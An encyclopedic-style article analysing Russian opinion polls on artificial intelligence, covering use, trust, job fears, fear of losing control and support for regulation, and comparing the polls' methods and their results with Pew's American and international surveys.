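# Russian public opinion on artificial intelligence

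## Who polls Russians about AI, and how use and trust have changed

Russian pollsters have asked the public about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2021. Their surveys cover who uses it, who trusts it, what people fear from it and what rules they want. Many questions are about *neiroseti* ("neural networks"), the everyday Russian word for generative AI tools. These include the American ChatGPT, the Chinese DeepSeek and two Russian products, GigaChat from the state-controlled bank Sber and Alisa AI from the internet company Yandex.

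Pollsters disagree about how Russians view AI. The Russian Public Opinion Research Center (VTsIOM), a state-owned pollster, describes Russians as technology optimists and titled one June 2026 release *AI That Worries (Americans) and Inspires (Russians)*. Other recent surveys find that majorities fear losing control of AI and want strict regulation. Some of the disagreement arises because the pollsters reached different people and asked different questions.

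### The pollsters

VTsIOM has two well-known rivals in Russian opinion research. One is the Public Opinion Foundation (FOM), a non-profit that began inside VTsIOM in 1991 and later separated from it. Its main client is Russia's Presidential Administration, according to the independent news outlet Meduza in *Nearly 1 in 4 Russians say they distrust Putin* (April 2026). FOM's weekly bulletin, *Dominanty* (2026), states that FOM questioned 1,500 people in 97 settlements across 51 regions for its regular survey in early July 2026.

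Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly half of Russians continue to use Telegram for news despite blocks* (2026) describes the Levada Center as independent. The Russian Justice Ministry put the center on the register of "foreign agents" in 2016. Levada interviews people at home. For *Use of the Internet, social networks, messengers, artificial intelligence* (2025), it interviewed 1,615 adults in 137 municipalities in March 2025.

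FOM and Levada have done little polling on AI. FOM's latest poll on the subject appears to date from April 2023, and Levada's appears to be that March 2025 survey. VTsIOM, the state's own pollster, supplies most of the repeated measurements, so anyone looking for a trend relies largely on its data.

Commercial firms fill some of the gap. ROMIR runs a yearly study with HSE University in Moscow, and 81.2% of the people in the first wave took part again in the second, according to ROMIR's *Practice vs. Panic*. This design is rare, and it can show whether individuals change their minds. Magram MR, another commercial pollster, supplied the figures in CNews' *Russians Are Not Ready to Pay for Educational Products Built on AI* (2026).

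Companies that sell AI also publish polls. Sber's laboratory has tracked attitudes for six years and reports that more than 80% of Russians support AI's development (Nechaev, 2026, *Attitudes to AI. More than 80% of Russians Support Its Development*). The bank VTB surveyed 1,500 adults in February 2026, but only in places with more than 100,000 inhabitants (www1.ru, 2026, *A Quarter of Russians Fear Losing Their Jobs Due to AI*). These figures may be accurate, but the sponsors choose the questions and decide which answers to release.

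### VTsIOM's two methods

Smak, Yushkina and colleagues (2026) describe two VTsIOM surveys in *Opinion Monitoring*, a digest of the pollster's results. The older one is "Sputnik", a daily telephone survey. VTsIOM draws a random sample from the complete list of landline and mobile numbers in use in Russia and interviews 1,600 people aged 18 and over. The newer one is "VTsIOM-Online", a probability-based panel, meaning a standing group of respondents who are recruited at random and cannot volunteer. VTsIOM invites them during the Sputnik calls to mobile phones, and they later fill in questionnaires online.

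This is a good design for an online survey, but the two sets of results shouldn't be plotted as a single trend. The phone sample represents all adults, including those who never go online. The panel represents internet users, and more narrowly those who answered a call, stayed to the end and agreed to further surveys. In Levada's March 2025 survey, 83% of adults went online at least several times a week, while a quarter of those aged 55 and over did not go online at all. Weighting can correct a panel's mix of ages and regions but can't make up for the absence of people who are offline.

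The interviews also differ: phone respondents hear the options once, from a stranger they may want to impress, while people answering on a screen read the whole list with nobody listening. Smak and colleagues give a maximum sampling error of 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points and add that question wording and the circumstances of fieldwork may introduce further bias. In polls about AI, this bias is much larger than the sampling error.

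### What wartime polling can distort

Russia has fought a full-scale war in Ukraine since February 2022, and its laws punish public criticism of the army. Answering a pollster's question about the president may therefore feel risky. Some people give the safe answer and others hang up, and pollsters have no sure way to tell frightened respondents from loyal ones.

Officials can also interfere after the interviews are over. Meduza reported, citing a single source at a Kremlin-loyal outlet, that in April 2026 the Presidential Administration's political staff advised publications to cite FOM's rating of Vladimir Putin or none at all. VTsIOM's approval rating for Putin had fallen for the seventh week running, to 65.6%, while FOM had 76% rating his performance positively. Meduza also notes that independent media have repeatedly reported manipulation of public opinion by VTsIOM. In this case, however,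 VTsIOM was publishing numbers that the Kremlin evidently disliked, which suggests that it doesn't simply publish what it is told to.

Questions about AI are less sensitive than questions about the president. Nobody risks prosecution for distrusting a chatbot, and there are no comparable reports of pressure over AI ratings. But fear of political topics can still affect AI polls. When FOM asked its July 2026 sample which events of the week had caught their attention, respondents talked about the war and the shelling of Russian regions. Anyone who avoids surveys because of such topics is also missing from the answers about AI. VTsIOM's online panel has the same gap because its members come from the phone survey. A few AI questions are also about the state, and respondents might hesitate to tell a state pollster that they object to surveillance cameras or to algorithms in government offices.

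### Trust

In FOM's April 2023 poll, 33% of Russians expected the rapid spread of neural networks to have bad consequences for humanity and 29% thought it was good, according to Interfax's *A third of Russians think rapid spread of AI endangers humanity* (2023). Among people over 60, 40% expected bad consequences. The pessimists mentioned mental decline, unemployment, growing dependence on AI and life-threatening technical failures.

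On 4 October 2024 VTsIOM asked 1,600 adults by phone about their trust in particular uses of AI, and the state news agency TASS reported the results in *To trust or not to trust* (2024). Trust was highest for virtual assistants such as smart speakers and chatbots (44%), followed by creative work (42%) and robotics (40%). It was far lower for the economy, social policy and military affairs (19% each), security (18%) and public administration (13%). The article opens by claiming that 44% of Russians highly trust AI, but that figure is only for virtual assistants. Consistent enthusiasts, who saw good effects in all three areas VTsIOM asked about, made up 8% of the sample, and consistent sceptics another 8%.

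Seven weeks later VTsIOM put the general question to 1,601 adults. In December it reported that 52% trusted AI technologies and 38% did not, according to TASS's *Over half of Russians trust AI technologies, survey shows*. Trust had not changed since 2022, although generative AI had become widely known in those two years, while distrust had risen by 6 points. The share with no clear view therefore fell from about 16% to about 10%, with the shift going entirely to distrust.

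Trust varied greatly by age in the same survey. *Russians Don't Want AI to Govern the State*, published by www1.ru, reported that 79% of 18- to 24-year-olds trusted AI. Among all those who trusted it, 34% pointed to its use in life-threatening jobs, 33% to an easier life and 32% to its objectivity. Among those who distrusted it, 28% mentioned malfunctions and errors, 26% AI slipping out of human control, 23% its use for selfish ends, 21% data leaks and 20% the degradation of the population. Since only people who distrusted AI gave these last reasons, the 26% who mentioned loss of control represent about one adult in ten.

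When VTsIOM asked respondents about a list of possible consequences, 92% saw potential benefits and 95% saw potential harm, so either figure alone would be misleading. Results on public administration also depend on the question. In October, 13% trusted AI there; in the later survey, 37% viewed its use there positively and 53% negatively. Support is unlikely to have tripled in seven weeks, and people may be willing to see a system tried without trusting it.

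The same caution applies to a more recent poll, which the state news agency RIA Novosti filed under the online retailer Ozon. More than half of respondents trusted AI, almost a third were neutral and one in ten distrusted it, according to the agency's *Poll Shows How Far Russians Trust AI* (2026). Distrust was 38% in 2024, but much of the drop probably comes from mild doubters choosing the neutral answer, for which the 2024 results leave little room. VTsIOM's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) suggests that Russians remain wary: a third doubted that AI would ever be able to decide on moral grounds, and most wanted a person to make the final decision.

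### Use

VTsIOM's figures for AI use fall before they rise. TASS's *Poll reveals majority of Russians use AI in their daily lives* reported that 63% of 1,600 adults, and 86–87% of the youngest groups, used AI in daily life in November 2024. TASS's *Poll reveals over half of Russian Internet users utilized AI in 2025* (2025) reported that only 51% had used it at least once in the year to September 2025. Russians had not given up AI between the surveys, since the 2024 figure included voice assistants (31%) and photo search or object recognition (19%) as well as text queries to ChatGPT and other neural networks (31%), while the tools people named in 2025 were nearly all generative. The 2025 report is also inconsistent about who was surveyed, calling the 1,600 respondents both "adult residents" and "Internet users". It almost certainly swaps two figures as well, because a sentence about how active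 young people are puts use at 81% among people over 34 and 41% among those under 35.

The best recent evidence is VTsIOM's *Neural Networks in Our Life*, published on 30 July 2026. VTsIOM surveyed its online panel on 25–27 June. The sample was 3,209 adults and the margin of error was 1.7 points, according to RIA Novosti's *Poll Shows How Many Russians Used Neural Networks in the Past Year* (2026). Among internet users, 78% had used neural networks in the past year, up from 73% six months earlier. Of those users, 58% used them at least once a week, up from 51%. Both rises are too large to be explained by sampling error. Even among people with minimal digital skills, 58% had tried neural networks. People mostly used Alisa AI to look things up (71%) and get household advice (46%), and used DeepSeek for writing, data work and explanations of difficult subjects.

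Weekly users are 58% of AI users, or about 45% of internet users. Levada finds that 83% of adults use the internet regularly. If nobody else uses AI, the 78% of internet users who do are roughly 65% of all adults.

In the same survey, 64% expected AI to bring them personally more benefit than harm over the next three to five years, and 19% expected more harm. Neither figure had changed in six months, although use had grown. *Most of Russia's Population Supports the Development of AI* (Karpenko, 2026), on the state broadcaster's website, presented this as majority support among the whole population. But the respondents were all online, and expecting some personal benefit is weaker than supporting a technology.

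VTsIOM's results also conflict with each other. In May 2026, half of the 1,600 adults it surveyed said they used AI every day, according to www1.ru's *Love, Faith, and Power* (2026). A month later, the panel found that 45% of internet users used neural networks *weekly*. Daily users cannot outnumber weekly ones, so the May respondents must have had something broader in mind, perhaps the AI inside phones, maps and search engines. *Study: Every Third Russian Uses AI Daily* (Rumyantseva, 2026) reports a poll that put daily use of AI services at 32% in October.

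Sources other than VTsIOM mostly report far lower figures. TASS's *One in four Russians use AI in daily life* (2025) reported a poll that Sber and the media company Rambler&Co ran on Rambler's sites. The audience-measurement firm Mediascope and the mobile operator Beeline worked from data on actual use, and their results appear in www1.ru's *Almost a third of Russians use AI at least once a month* (2025) and *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026).

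| Date | Who measured it | Population | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Levada Center | 1,615 adults, at home | Uses AI, ChatGPT, neural networks, regularly or sometimes | 17% |
| October 2025 | Mediascope, in www1.ru | People aged 12 and over | Used an AI site or app within a month | 26% |
| October 2025 | Sber and Rambler, in TASS | 130,000 visitors to Rambler's sites | Uses AI in daily life, regularly or occasionally | One in four |
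| January–March 2026 | Beeline, in www1.ru | "Russians", from anonymised data | Uses AI | One in nine |
| November 2026 | Magram MR, in CNews | "Citizens" | Uses AI regularly | 50% |

Much of the gap arises because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who tried a chatbot twice last winter would count toward VTsIOM's 78%, but would probably tell Sber and Rambler that they don't use AI in daily life. The Rambler sample is also limited to people who visited those sites and chose to answer. Its 130,000 responses give a precise result for visitors willing to answer, but little information about the country as a whole.

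Levada's 17% is harder to explain away. The interviewers reached offline and older people whom an online panel misses, and 95% of respondents aged 55 and over did not use AI. Across the whole sample, 41% said they were hearing of such tools for the first time. The survey is 20 months old, a long time for this subject.

Mediascope's data suggest that people may also overstate their use. VTsIOM's late-2025 figures imply that about 31% of all adults use neural networks every week, on the same assumption about offline people, yet Mediascope recorded 26% over a whole month. But traffic data can miss some use. In Beeline's ranking, Alisa AI had a 67% share and ChatGPT 7%, whereas in a VTsIOM survey of internet users that TASS reported in December 2025, ChatGPT led with 38% and Alisa AI had 18%. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, so many people reach it through a virtual private network, and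 operators can't easily see what passes through one. The true level of regular use is probably between the traffic data and the survey answers.

In *Measurement of AI Literacy of Russian Adults*, Davydov and Fedorov (2026) asked 1,600 people in VTsIOM's phone survey to rate their own skill with five types of AI tool on a five-point scale, and combined the ratings into an index. They conclude that AI is spreading "from below", and that skill varies across social and demographic groups. Fedorov is VTsIOM's general director, so this evidence also comes from the state pollster. The index measures confidence more directly than competence, because nobody in the study had to spot a chatbot's mistake, and people who have never noticed one may well rate themselves highly.

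## The case that Russians are optimists about AI

VTsIOM's best evidence that Russians are optimists about AI is a comparison with Americans. In May 2026 it asked Russians questions that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, had asked Americans eleven months earlier. Half of the Americans were mainly worried about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with a quarter of the Russians. Most comparisons between AI polls fail because the pollsters asked different questions, and repeating Pew's questions largely avoids that problem.

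### The two surveys

VTsIOM surveyed 1,600 adults from its online panel on 9–10 May 2026, according to Prime's *Every Fifth Russian Uses AI Almost Constantly, Poll Shows* (2026). *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of Pew's survey of 5,023 US adults on 9–15 June 2025. Pew also uses a standing panel, which it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses.

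The Russian figures below come from VTsIOM's release, reports by Prime, TASS and www1.ru, and the weekly Argumenty Nedeli's article *Russians Fear Artificial Intelligence Less Than Americans* (2026).

| Answer | Russia, May 2026 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 25% | 50% |
| More excited than concerned | 21% | 10% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 47% | 38% |
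| AI's benefits to society are high | 41% | 25% |
| AI's risks to society are high | 52% | 57% |
| Of these, risks are very high | 15% | 25% |
| Worried that people will get worse at doing things on their own | 78% | 82% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 59% | 47% |
| Interact with AI almost constantly | 19% | 5% |

VTsIOM has a strong case on the first four lines. Russians were half as likely as Americans to be mainly worried, twice as likely to be mainly excited, and much more likely to see large benefits.

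The comparison also holds with newer American data. Pew Research Center (2026) repeated the question with 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, about six weeks after VTsIOM's fieldwork. It found 52% mainly concerned, 9% mainly excited and 37% equally both, so the gap with Russia had grown slightly. Pew's yearly figures, in *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, show that concern rose sharply from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has barely moved since.

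Another 2026 Pew Research Center report found that Americans were also using chatbots more while their views of AI tilted negative, even among younger adults. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 49% had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, but 31% expected AI to affect their own lives for the worse and only 23% for the better. Russian internet users were more optimistic, with 64% expecting more personal benefit than harm. The two questions offered different answer options, so the size of the difference means little, but its direction supports VTsIOM.

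### Where both publics draw the line

Russians' optimism about AI has limits, which are close to those of Americans. In Russia, 59% wanted AI to have no part in governing the country, compared with 60% in the United States. In both countries, 73% rejected its advice on religious faith. More Russians than Americans (77% compared with 66%) opposed any role for AI in judging whether two people could fall in love.

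Russians and Americans differ most on using AI to detect fraud and financial crime. TASS reported that 61% of Russians wanted AI to play a large part in detecting financial crime, while 35% of Americans did. According to www1.ru, 58% of Russians would also entrust it with finding fraud in benefit claims; in Pew's survey, 32% of Americans wanted it to play a big role there. The disagreement is mostly about how much of the work AI should do, since few Americans objected to such uses. Another 35% of Americans would give AI a small role in detecting financial crime, bringing the total in favour to 70%.

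It is unclear why Russians would hand over more to AI. They may think poorly of the people who do these jobs now, and may like that AI can't take bribes. Objectivity was among the main reasons Russians gave VTsIOM for trusting AI in 2024. Russians were also less opposed to letting AI help choose jurors (38% wanted it to have no role, compared with 47% of Americans). The same people who would let AI look for wrongdoing mostly refuse to let it govern, so they are enthusiastic about AI as a tool under someone else's authority. Ksenia Demina, an expert at VTsIOM, similarly told www1.ru that people accept AI as a reliable technical tool but become stricter where they expect sincerity and personal involvement.

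Answers about AI-written material were mixed in the same way. Prime reported that 68% of Russians and 71% of Americans would think worse of a political candidate if they learned that AI had written the candidate's speech. The figures for a treatment plan were 44% and 45%. The two publics differed noticeably only on news articles, with 45% of Russians and 56% of Americans saying they would think worse of one written by AI.

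VTsIOM had repeated a Pew question before, about doctors who rely on AI for diagnosis and treatment. According to a report reposted on bizon.ru, 49% of Russians and 60% of Americans would feel uncomfortable with this, while 40% of Russians and 39% of Americans would be at ease. The gap in discomfort came from people who took neither side, about one in ten in Russia and hardly anyone in the United States, so lower worry in a Russian poll doesn't always mean greater enthusiasm.

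### Feelings and risks

Russians and Americans are 25 points apart on worry but only 5 points apart on risk. The 5-point gap is small, though probably real given the sampling error in both surveys. More Russians rated AI's risks to society as high (52%) than rated its benefits as high (41%), which weakens the case that they are optimists. Among Americans, the gap between risks and benefits was much larger, at 57% to 25%. Most of the difference between the two publics is therefore that Russians expect more benefit from AI.

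Russians' fears about AI are less intense than Americans'. 15% of Russians called the risks very high, compared with 25% of Americans. But similar shares, 78% of Russians and 82% of Americans, fear that people will lose the ability to do things for themselves.

Even a specific fear such as loss of control may be about as common in Russia as in the United States. Kennedy and colleagues asked the 57% of Americans who saw high risks to explain why in their own words, and 17% of them mentioned people's ability to control AI. That is about one in ten American adults, close to the Russian share in VTsIOM's 2024 survey. The questions differed, and each counted only people who were already negative about AI, but there is no sign here that Russians are much less worried about losing control.

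Translation could account for part of the gap in feeling. Argumenty Nedeli gives the Russian verbs as *bespokoit* ("troubles", "worries") and *voodushevlyaet* ("inspires", "heartens"). "Concerned" is a mild word in English, and many people who are "concerned" about something would hesitate to say it troubles them. Rating risks as high or low depends less on such shades of meaning, and the two countries' answers are closest on that question. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it could hardly account for all 25 points.

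The largest group of Russian respondents, 47%, was equally concerned and excited about AI, and slightly more of the rest were concerned than excited. VTsIOM's headline, that AI "inspires" Russians, fits only one respondent in five without qualification. The data do support the more careful claim in the text of the release, that Russians are more enthusiastic than Americans. Argumenty Nedeli also quotes VTsIOM as finding that Russians look more optimistic when compared with Americans.

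Ambivalent people can also pick a side when a pollster presses them to choose. In September 2026 RIA Novosti's *Poll: Three Quarters of Americans Are Worried About AI's Development* reported a CNN survey in which three quarters of Americans felt more fear and concern than hope and enthusiasm. Three months earlier, Pew had found that 52% were mainly concerned. The figures probably differ because CNN's question left little room for a middle answer and most ambivalent people chose worry. If ambivalent Russians split in the same proportion, about 54% of all Russian respondents would be mainly worried. They might well split differently, but the 25% who chose worry when they had a middle option is a low estimate of how many Russians lean that way.

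### Internet users against all adults

VTsIOM's release compares "Russian internet users" with "American internet users", but the second label is wrong. Pew's sample represents all US adults, while the Russian panel leaves out people who are offline. In Pew's survey, 4,842 people answered online and 181 by telephone, and Pew weighted the results to match how often Americans use the internet.

This makes Russians look more optimistic than they are, because people who spend less time online tend to be more worried about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports this pattern in many of the countries Pew surveyed. In Greece, 20% of people who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of everyone else.

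Levada's 2025 figures imply that about 17% of Russian adults are not regular internet users, and so are missing from the survey. If they were as worried as Americans, the share of all Russian adults who are mainly worried would be about 29%. If all of them were mainly worried, it would be 38%, still 12 points below the American figure. If none of them were excited, the excited share would fall from 21% to 17%, still well above the American 10%. The difference in who was surveyed therefore makes the gap look larger than it is, but can't explain all of it.

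The panel may also be unrepresentative of Russians who *are* online. In the VTsIOM survey, 59% said they had heard or read a lot about AI. The highest figure among the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 international survey was 53%, in Japan. Awareness is rising quickly (by 7 points in a year in the United States), which would explain some of the gap, but Levada's home interviews in March 2025 found much less familiarity with AI. People who join online panels are probably more interested in technology than the average internet user, and people who have heard a lot about AI are more often excited by it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

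Heavier use of AI could also explain the Russian mood. Use and enthusiasm do go together in Pew's US data. Among Americans who interact with AI several times a day or more, 42% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited, compared with 62% and 4% of those who do so less than several times a week. But even if all Americans answered as the heavy users did, they would still be 17 points more worried than VTsIOM's Russians, although the gap in excitement would shrink from 11 points to 5.

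Russians and Americans differ less in their use of AI than the gap between 19% and 5% implies. Half of the Russian respondents used AI daily, and 46% of Americans in Pew's survey interacted with it at least once a day. The two publics differ in how many people answer "almost constantly", but someone with an assistant on their phone could reasonably choose either that or "several times a day". The eleven months between the surveys also matter more for use than for feelings, because American use was rising. The share of Americans interacting with AI several times a day or more rose from 27% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

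### Russia beside 25 other countries

A comparison between two countries can't show which is unusual. Pew's international survey helps, although it did not include Russia. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, mostly by telephone or face to face. The American figures are those from June 2025.

| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited |
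|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% |
| *Median of 25 countries* | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Turkey | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| *Russia (VTsIOM, 2026)* | 25% | 47% | 21% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |

Russia would come near the optimistic end of this list, with only four countries less worried and three more excited. Still, its level of concern is closer to the median than the American level is, at 9 points below compared with 16 points above. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) noted that only Italy matched the American level. Almost any country would look optimistic beside the United States, so VTsIOM's headline depended largely on its choice of comparison.

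Adjusting for offline adults raises the share of Russians who are worried to about 29%, the same as Germany's and close to Sweden's, and few people would call Germans technology optimists. Only in Israel and South Korea were more people mainly excited than mainly concerned. Russia is not optimistic by that stricter test, since 21% were mainly excited and 25% mainly concerned.

These placements are approximate. VTsIOM's data are a year newer than most of Pew's and come from an online panel, whereas interviewers spoke to most of Pew's foreign respondents. The surveys also introduced AI differently. Pew Research Center (2025) first told its foreign respondents what AI was, giving speech and picture recognition as examples. These mild examples may have made people a little less worried, which would make the foreign figures for worry slightly low compared with Russia's.

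Other research also places the United States among the more worried countries. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute that compiles surveys from more than 30 countries, found the most optimism in Southeast Asia and more scepticism in North America and Europe. The Russian scholar Goffe, in *Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, also finds Western societies more cautious than developing economies, and attributes the difference mainly to education and cultural identity. Pew's results fit that division only loosely, because Brazil (48% mainly concerned) is nearly as worried as the United States, while Sweden and Germany are below the median level of concern.

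Confidence in regulators may explain part of the variation. In 19 of the countries that Pew surveyed, people who were excited about AI were more likely than worried people to trust their own country to regulate it. Indians were among the least worried, and 89% of them trusted their country to do so, compared with 22% of Greeks, who were among the most worried. Americans were split, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not. Pew has no matching figure for Russia, where people may be reluctant to tell a pollster that they distrust the government.

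## The case that Russians are worried: jobs, loss of control and demand for rules

The two readings of Russian opinion conflict most directly over jobs. In June 2026 VTsIOM's general director, Valery Fedorov, called Russians "techno-optimists" who, unlike Americans and Western Europeans, see no threat to their jobs from AI. He said this was because Russians all consider themselves unique and therefore irreplaceable, and he expected the attitude to last for quite a long time despite AI's rapid development, according to Prime's *VTsIOM Explains Why Russians Are Not Afraid of AI* (2026).

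By November Fedorov was less reassuring. In RIA Novosti's *Russians Are Sure AI Will Not Replace Them at Work* (2026), he said nearly all Russians still believed that no robot could replace them, but he now called such beliefs illusions and was certain that fear would grow once people began to lose them. He gave no date, so both forecasts could still come true. Neither article gives a survey figure for the claim that nearly everyone feels irreplaceable.

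### Jobs

Polls that asked about job loss contradict Fedorov. In the bank VTB's February 2026 survey, reported by www1.ru, about a quarter of respondents feared their employer would replace them with AI within five to ten years. In September the research company MAR Consult found that 34% rated the chance of replacement as high or very high, according to Open Systems' *Most Russians Are Worried About AI Risks and Demand Strict Regulation* (2026). ROMIR and HSE University had already asked about job loss in *Information Technologies as Perceived by Russians* (2024) and repeated the question in the study's second wave (2025). The AI developer MWS AI reported the lowest figure, according to iXBT's *Russians Fear Dependence on AI Most of All* (2026).

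| Survey | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ROMIR and HSE, 2024 | Worried that technology could replace them or people close to them at work | 34.5% |
| ROMIR and HSE, 2025 | The same | 29.1% |
| VTB, February 2026 | Fear that their employer will replace them with AI in 5–10 years | About 25% |
| MWS AI, June 2026 | Afraid of being left without work because of AI | 9% |
| MAR Consult, September 2026 | High or very high chance that AI will replace them, or do a substantial part of their job, in 5–10 years | 34% |

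MAR Consult's figure probably overstates the fear, because its question covered two different outcomes. An accountant who expects AI to take over half the paperwork could answer "high" and still welcome the change. Another 34% rated the chance as low or very low, and 20% as medium. Women were more likely than men to see a high chance (39% compared with 27%). People aged 55 to 65 were the calmest, with 53% calling the chance low or the question irrelevant, but many of them will have retired within ten years.

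VTB asked directly about fear, so its figure of a quarter is the better estimate, at least for cities. Its survey left out smaller places, where fewer people do the office work that chatbots can take over. Only 7% of respondents had come across a case of someone losing a job to AI, and 21% had heard of one. Most of the fear is therefore about something people have not yet seen happen, and it could grow quickly if layoffs became common.

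The 9% from MWS AI may be compatible with the other results, because the headline ranks fears against each other, with dependence on AI first. If respondents had to name their main fear, someone worried about both would have counted only under dependence. MWS AI also sells the technology. *Russians Rate Their Fear of Being Replaced by AI* (Lenta.ru, 2026) reports that half of the middle and senior managers polled by the task-tracking service Weeek and the online school pmclub feared layoffs more than replacement by AI.

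Fedorov's explanation has some support. Nearly half of the respondents in Sber's poll on Rambler's sites thought that AI could not replicate human emotions, creativity, intuition or critical thinking, according to TASS. In a 2024 survey by ROMIR and HSE, 58% of respondents considered AI worse than people at creative work, and only 15% considered it better. Many Russians seem to think that people have something AI lacks, though they were not a majority in Sber's poll. Fedorov himself saw a weakness in this belief, because AI now does creative work while people still do the routine and physical jobs that algorithms were supposed to take.

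### Is fear growing?

In June 2026 several Russian outlets reported that fear of AI was growing, based on a survey of 3,000 adults by the recruitment site SuperJob. Lenta.ru's *More Russians Are Worried About the Development of AI* (2026) reported that the share of economically active Russians who were not afraid had fallen from 55% to 49% in a year. Channel Five's *Neural Networks Are Scarier* (2026) said Russians had become more likely to fear AI.

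The rest of SuperJob's figures barely support these headlines. The undecided rose from 33% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. Subtracting the confident and the undecided from 100% leaves 12% who were afraid in 2025 and 13% in 2026, a difference well within sampling error. Fewer people were confident, and nearly all of the net shift was to "hard to say". Those people may be becoming afraid, or they may have found that AI was changing too fast for them to have a settled view.

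SuperJob's breakdowns by group are more informative than its trend. Only 41% of women were unafraid, compared with 58% of men. Among people earning at least 150,000 roubles a month, 60% were unafraid, compared with 44% of those earning less than 100,000, who would have less to fall back on if they lost their jobs. Half of designers and marketers were unafraid, which is about the average for the whole sample. Lenta.ru presented these two groups as among the most anxious, but they stand out only in comparison with programmers (79%) and public relations staff (80%).

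Respondents' main fear was losing their jobs to AI. They also mentioned uncontrollable situations, a machine uprising, fraud, data leaks and the death of culture.

### Loss of control

In an online poll of 1,800 adults from 3–6 November 2026, published by the popular-science site Naked Science, 60% called fears that AI could escape human control justified and 31% called them exaggerated, according to Lenta.ru's *Russia Takes Fright at Losing Control of AI* (2026). The share who called them justified rose steadily with age, from 49% of people under 30 to 68% of those over 60. It differed little between men (57%) and women (61%), or between people with a university degree (62%) and those without one (57%).

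Lenta.ru does not name the firm that ran the poll or give the exact question. It reports a maximum error of 2.31 points, which is what the standard formula gives for a random sample of 1,800. That figure means little unless the sample was random, and the article does not explain how the pollster found respondents.

The larger problem is that people can judge a fear to be justified without feeling it themselves. Many would call the fear of a plane crash reasonable without being afraid to fly. Choosing the other answer, "exaggerated", means saying that worried people are overdoing it, which few will want to do about a technology they don't understand. Lenta.ru blurred this distinction by saying that people "share" the fears they consider justified, and then running a headline about a frightened country. Only 18% said the fears were *definitely* justified, while 41% chose "rather justified".

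In ROMIR and HSE's 2024 survey, 34.4% of respondents were worried that AI could overcome its programmed limits and escape its creators' control, and 38.5% said in answer to a separate question that this was possible. A similar share, 32.8%, worried that AI, robots or technology in general would threaten humanity's existence. www1.ru's *I'll be back* (2025) reports that 32% of respondents in a poll by the Telegram channel 360.ru and the survey service Anketolog thought AI might lead to a machine uprising.

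A third of respondents were worried in the 2024 survey and three fifths in Naked Science's poll, but these results can reflect the same opinions. In the 2024 survey, 22.9% were not worried about AI escaping control and 43% took neither side. Among those who took a side, 60% were worried, the same share as in Naked Science's poll. The exact match is a coincidence, since the surveys were more than two years apart and asked different questions. But Naked Science's poll, like CNN's in the United States, seems to have left little room for a middle answer, so most of the undecided 43% would have had to pick a side in it.

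Perhaps a third of Russians worry about this danger when a pollster raises it, but far fewer mention it unprompted. About one adult in ten did so in VTsIOM's 2024 survey, which is a low estimate because it counted only people who distrusted AI.

In the 2025 wave, people who believed that AI would escape its creators' control were more likely than others to take steps to protect their personal data. But in 2024, only 30% of those who feared bad scenarios were doing anything about them or were ready to.

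### The fears that come first

Russians worry more about fraud and losing personal data than about losing their jobs to AI or AI going rogue. In 2025, 60.6% of ROMIR and HSE's respondents were worried about fraud and financial losses from leaked bank data, and 59.2% about losing personal data or access to their accounts, twice the share worried about being replaced at work. Yet more than half of the 1.1 million posts and articles about technology that the researchers also analysed concerned its threat to human employment, so Russians' worries evidently don't simply follow what they read.

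The ranking is similar in other surveys. In MAR Consult's survey, 52% were worried about algorithmic errors that endanger life or health, 47% about manipulation and fakes, and 45% about AI replacing people at work. More people worried about replacement in general than expected to be replaced themselves. The social network Odnoklassniki and the site Nauka Mail asked more than 2,700 Nauka Mail visitors what bothered them about using AI. The most common answers were fraud and impersonation (21%), false information (19%) and fake photos and videos (17%), according to Lenta.ru's *Russians Rate Their Level of Trust in AI* (2026).

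Russians are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on others than on themselves. Most VTsIOM respondents feared that people in general would lose skills, but when VTB asked people how AI had affected their own memory, attention and thinking, 32% reported a good effect and 17% a bad one.

### Demand for rules

More Russians support regulation than report any of these fears. In MAR Consult's survey, 69% backed a law that would strictly regulate the development and use of AI in Russia, while 16% thought regulation unnecessary. People must be told when they are dealing with AI, according to 73%. The company was studying what Russians expected of Law 243-FZ, the 2026 law on support for AI development. Open Systems gives no sample size or method, and the oldest age group it mentions is 55 to 65, so the survey may have left out older pensioners.

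Older people were most likely to want rules. Among those aged 55 to 65, 85% supported a strict law. In the same group, 91% wanted to be told about AI, compared with 49% of 18- to 24-year-olds. Young people use AI more, and many may assume they can recognise it.

Not all of the 69% who backed the law were frightened of AI. In the same survey, 29% viewed neural networks positively and 30% were neutral, saying the main thing was to control them. Only 24% were wary and 9% negative. Even if everyone who was not positive or neutral backed the law, at least 28% of the whole sample must have supported it while feeling positive or neutral about AI.

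MAR Consult's respondents were also less united on particular measures:

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Ban on AI in critical decisions, such as those in courts and medicine | 47% |
| Developers' liability for errors | 43% |
| Mandatory certification | 38% |
| Labelling of AI content | 38% |
| Fines | 27% |

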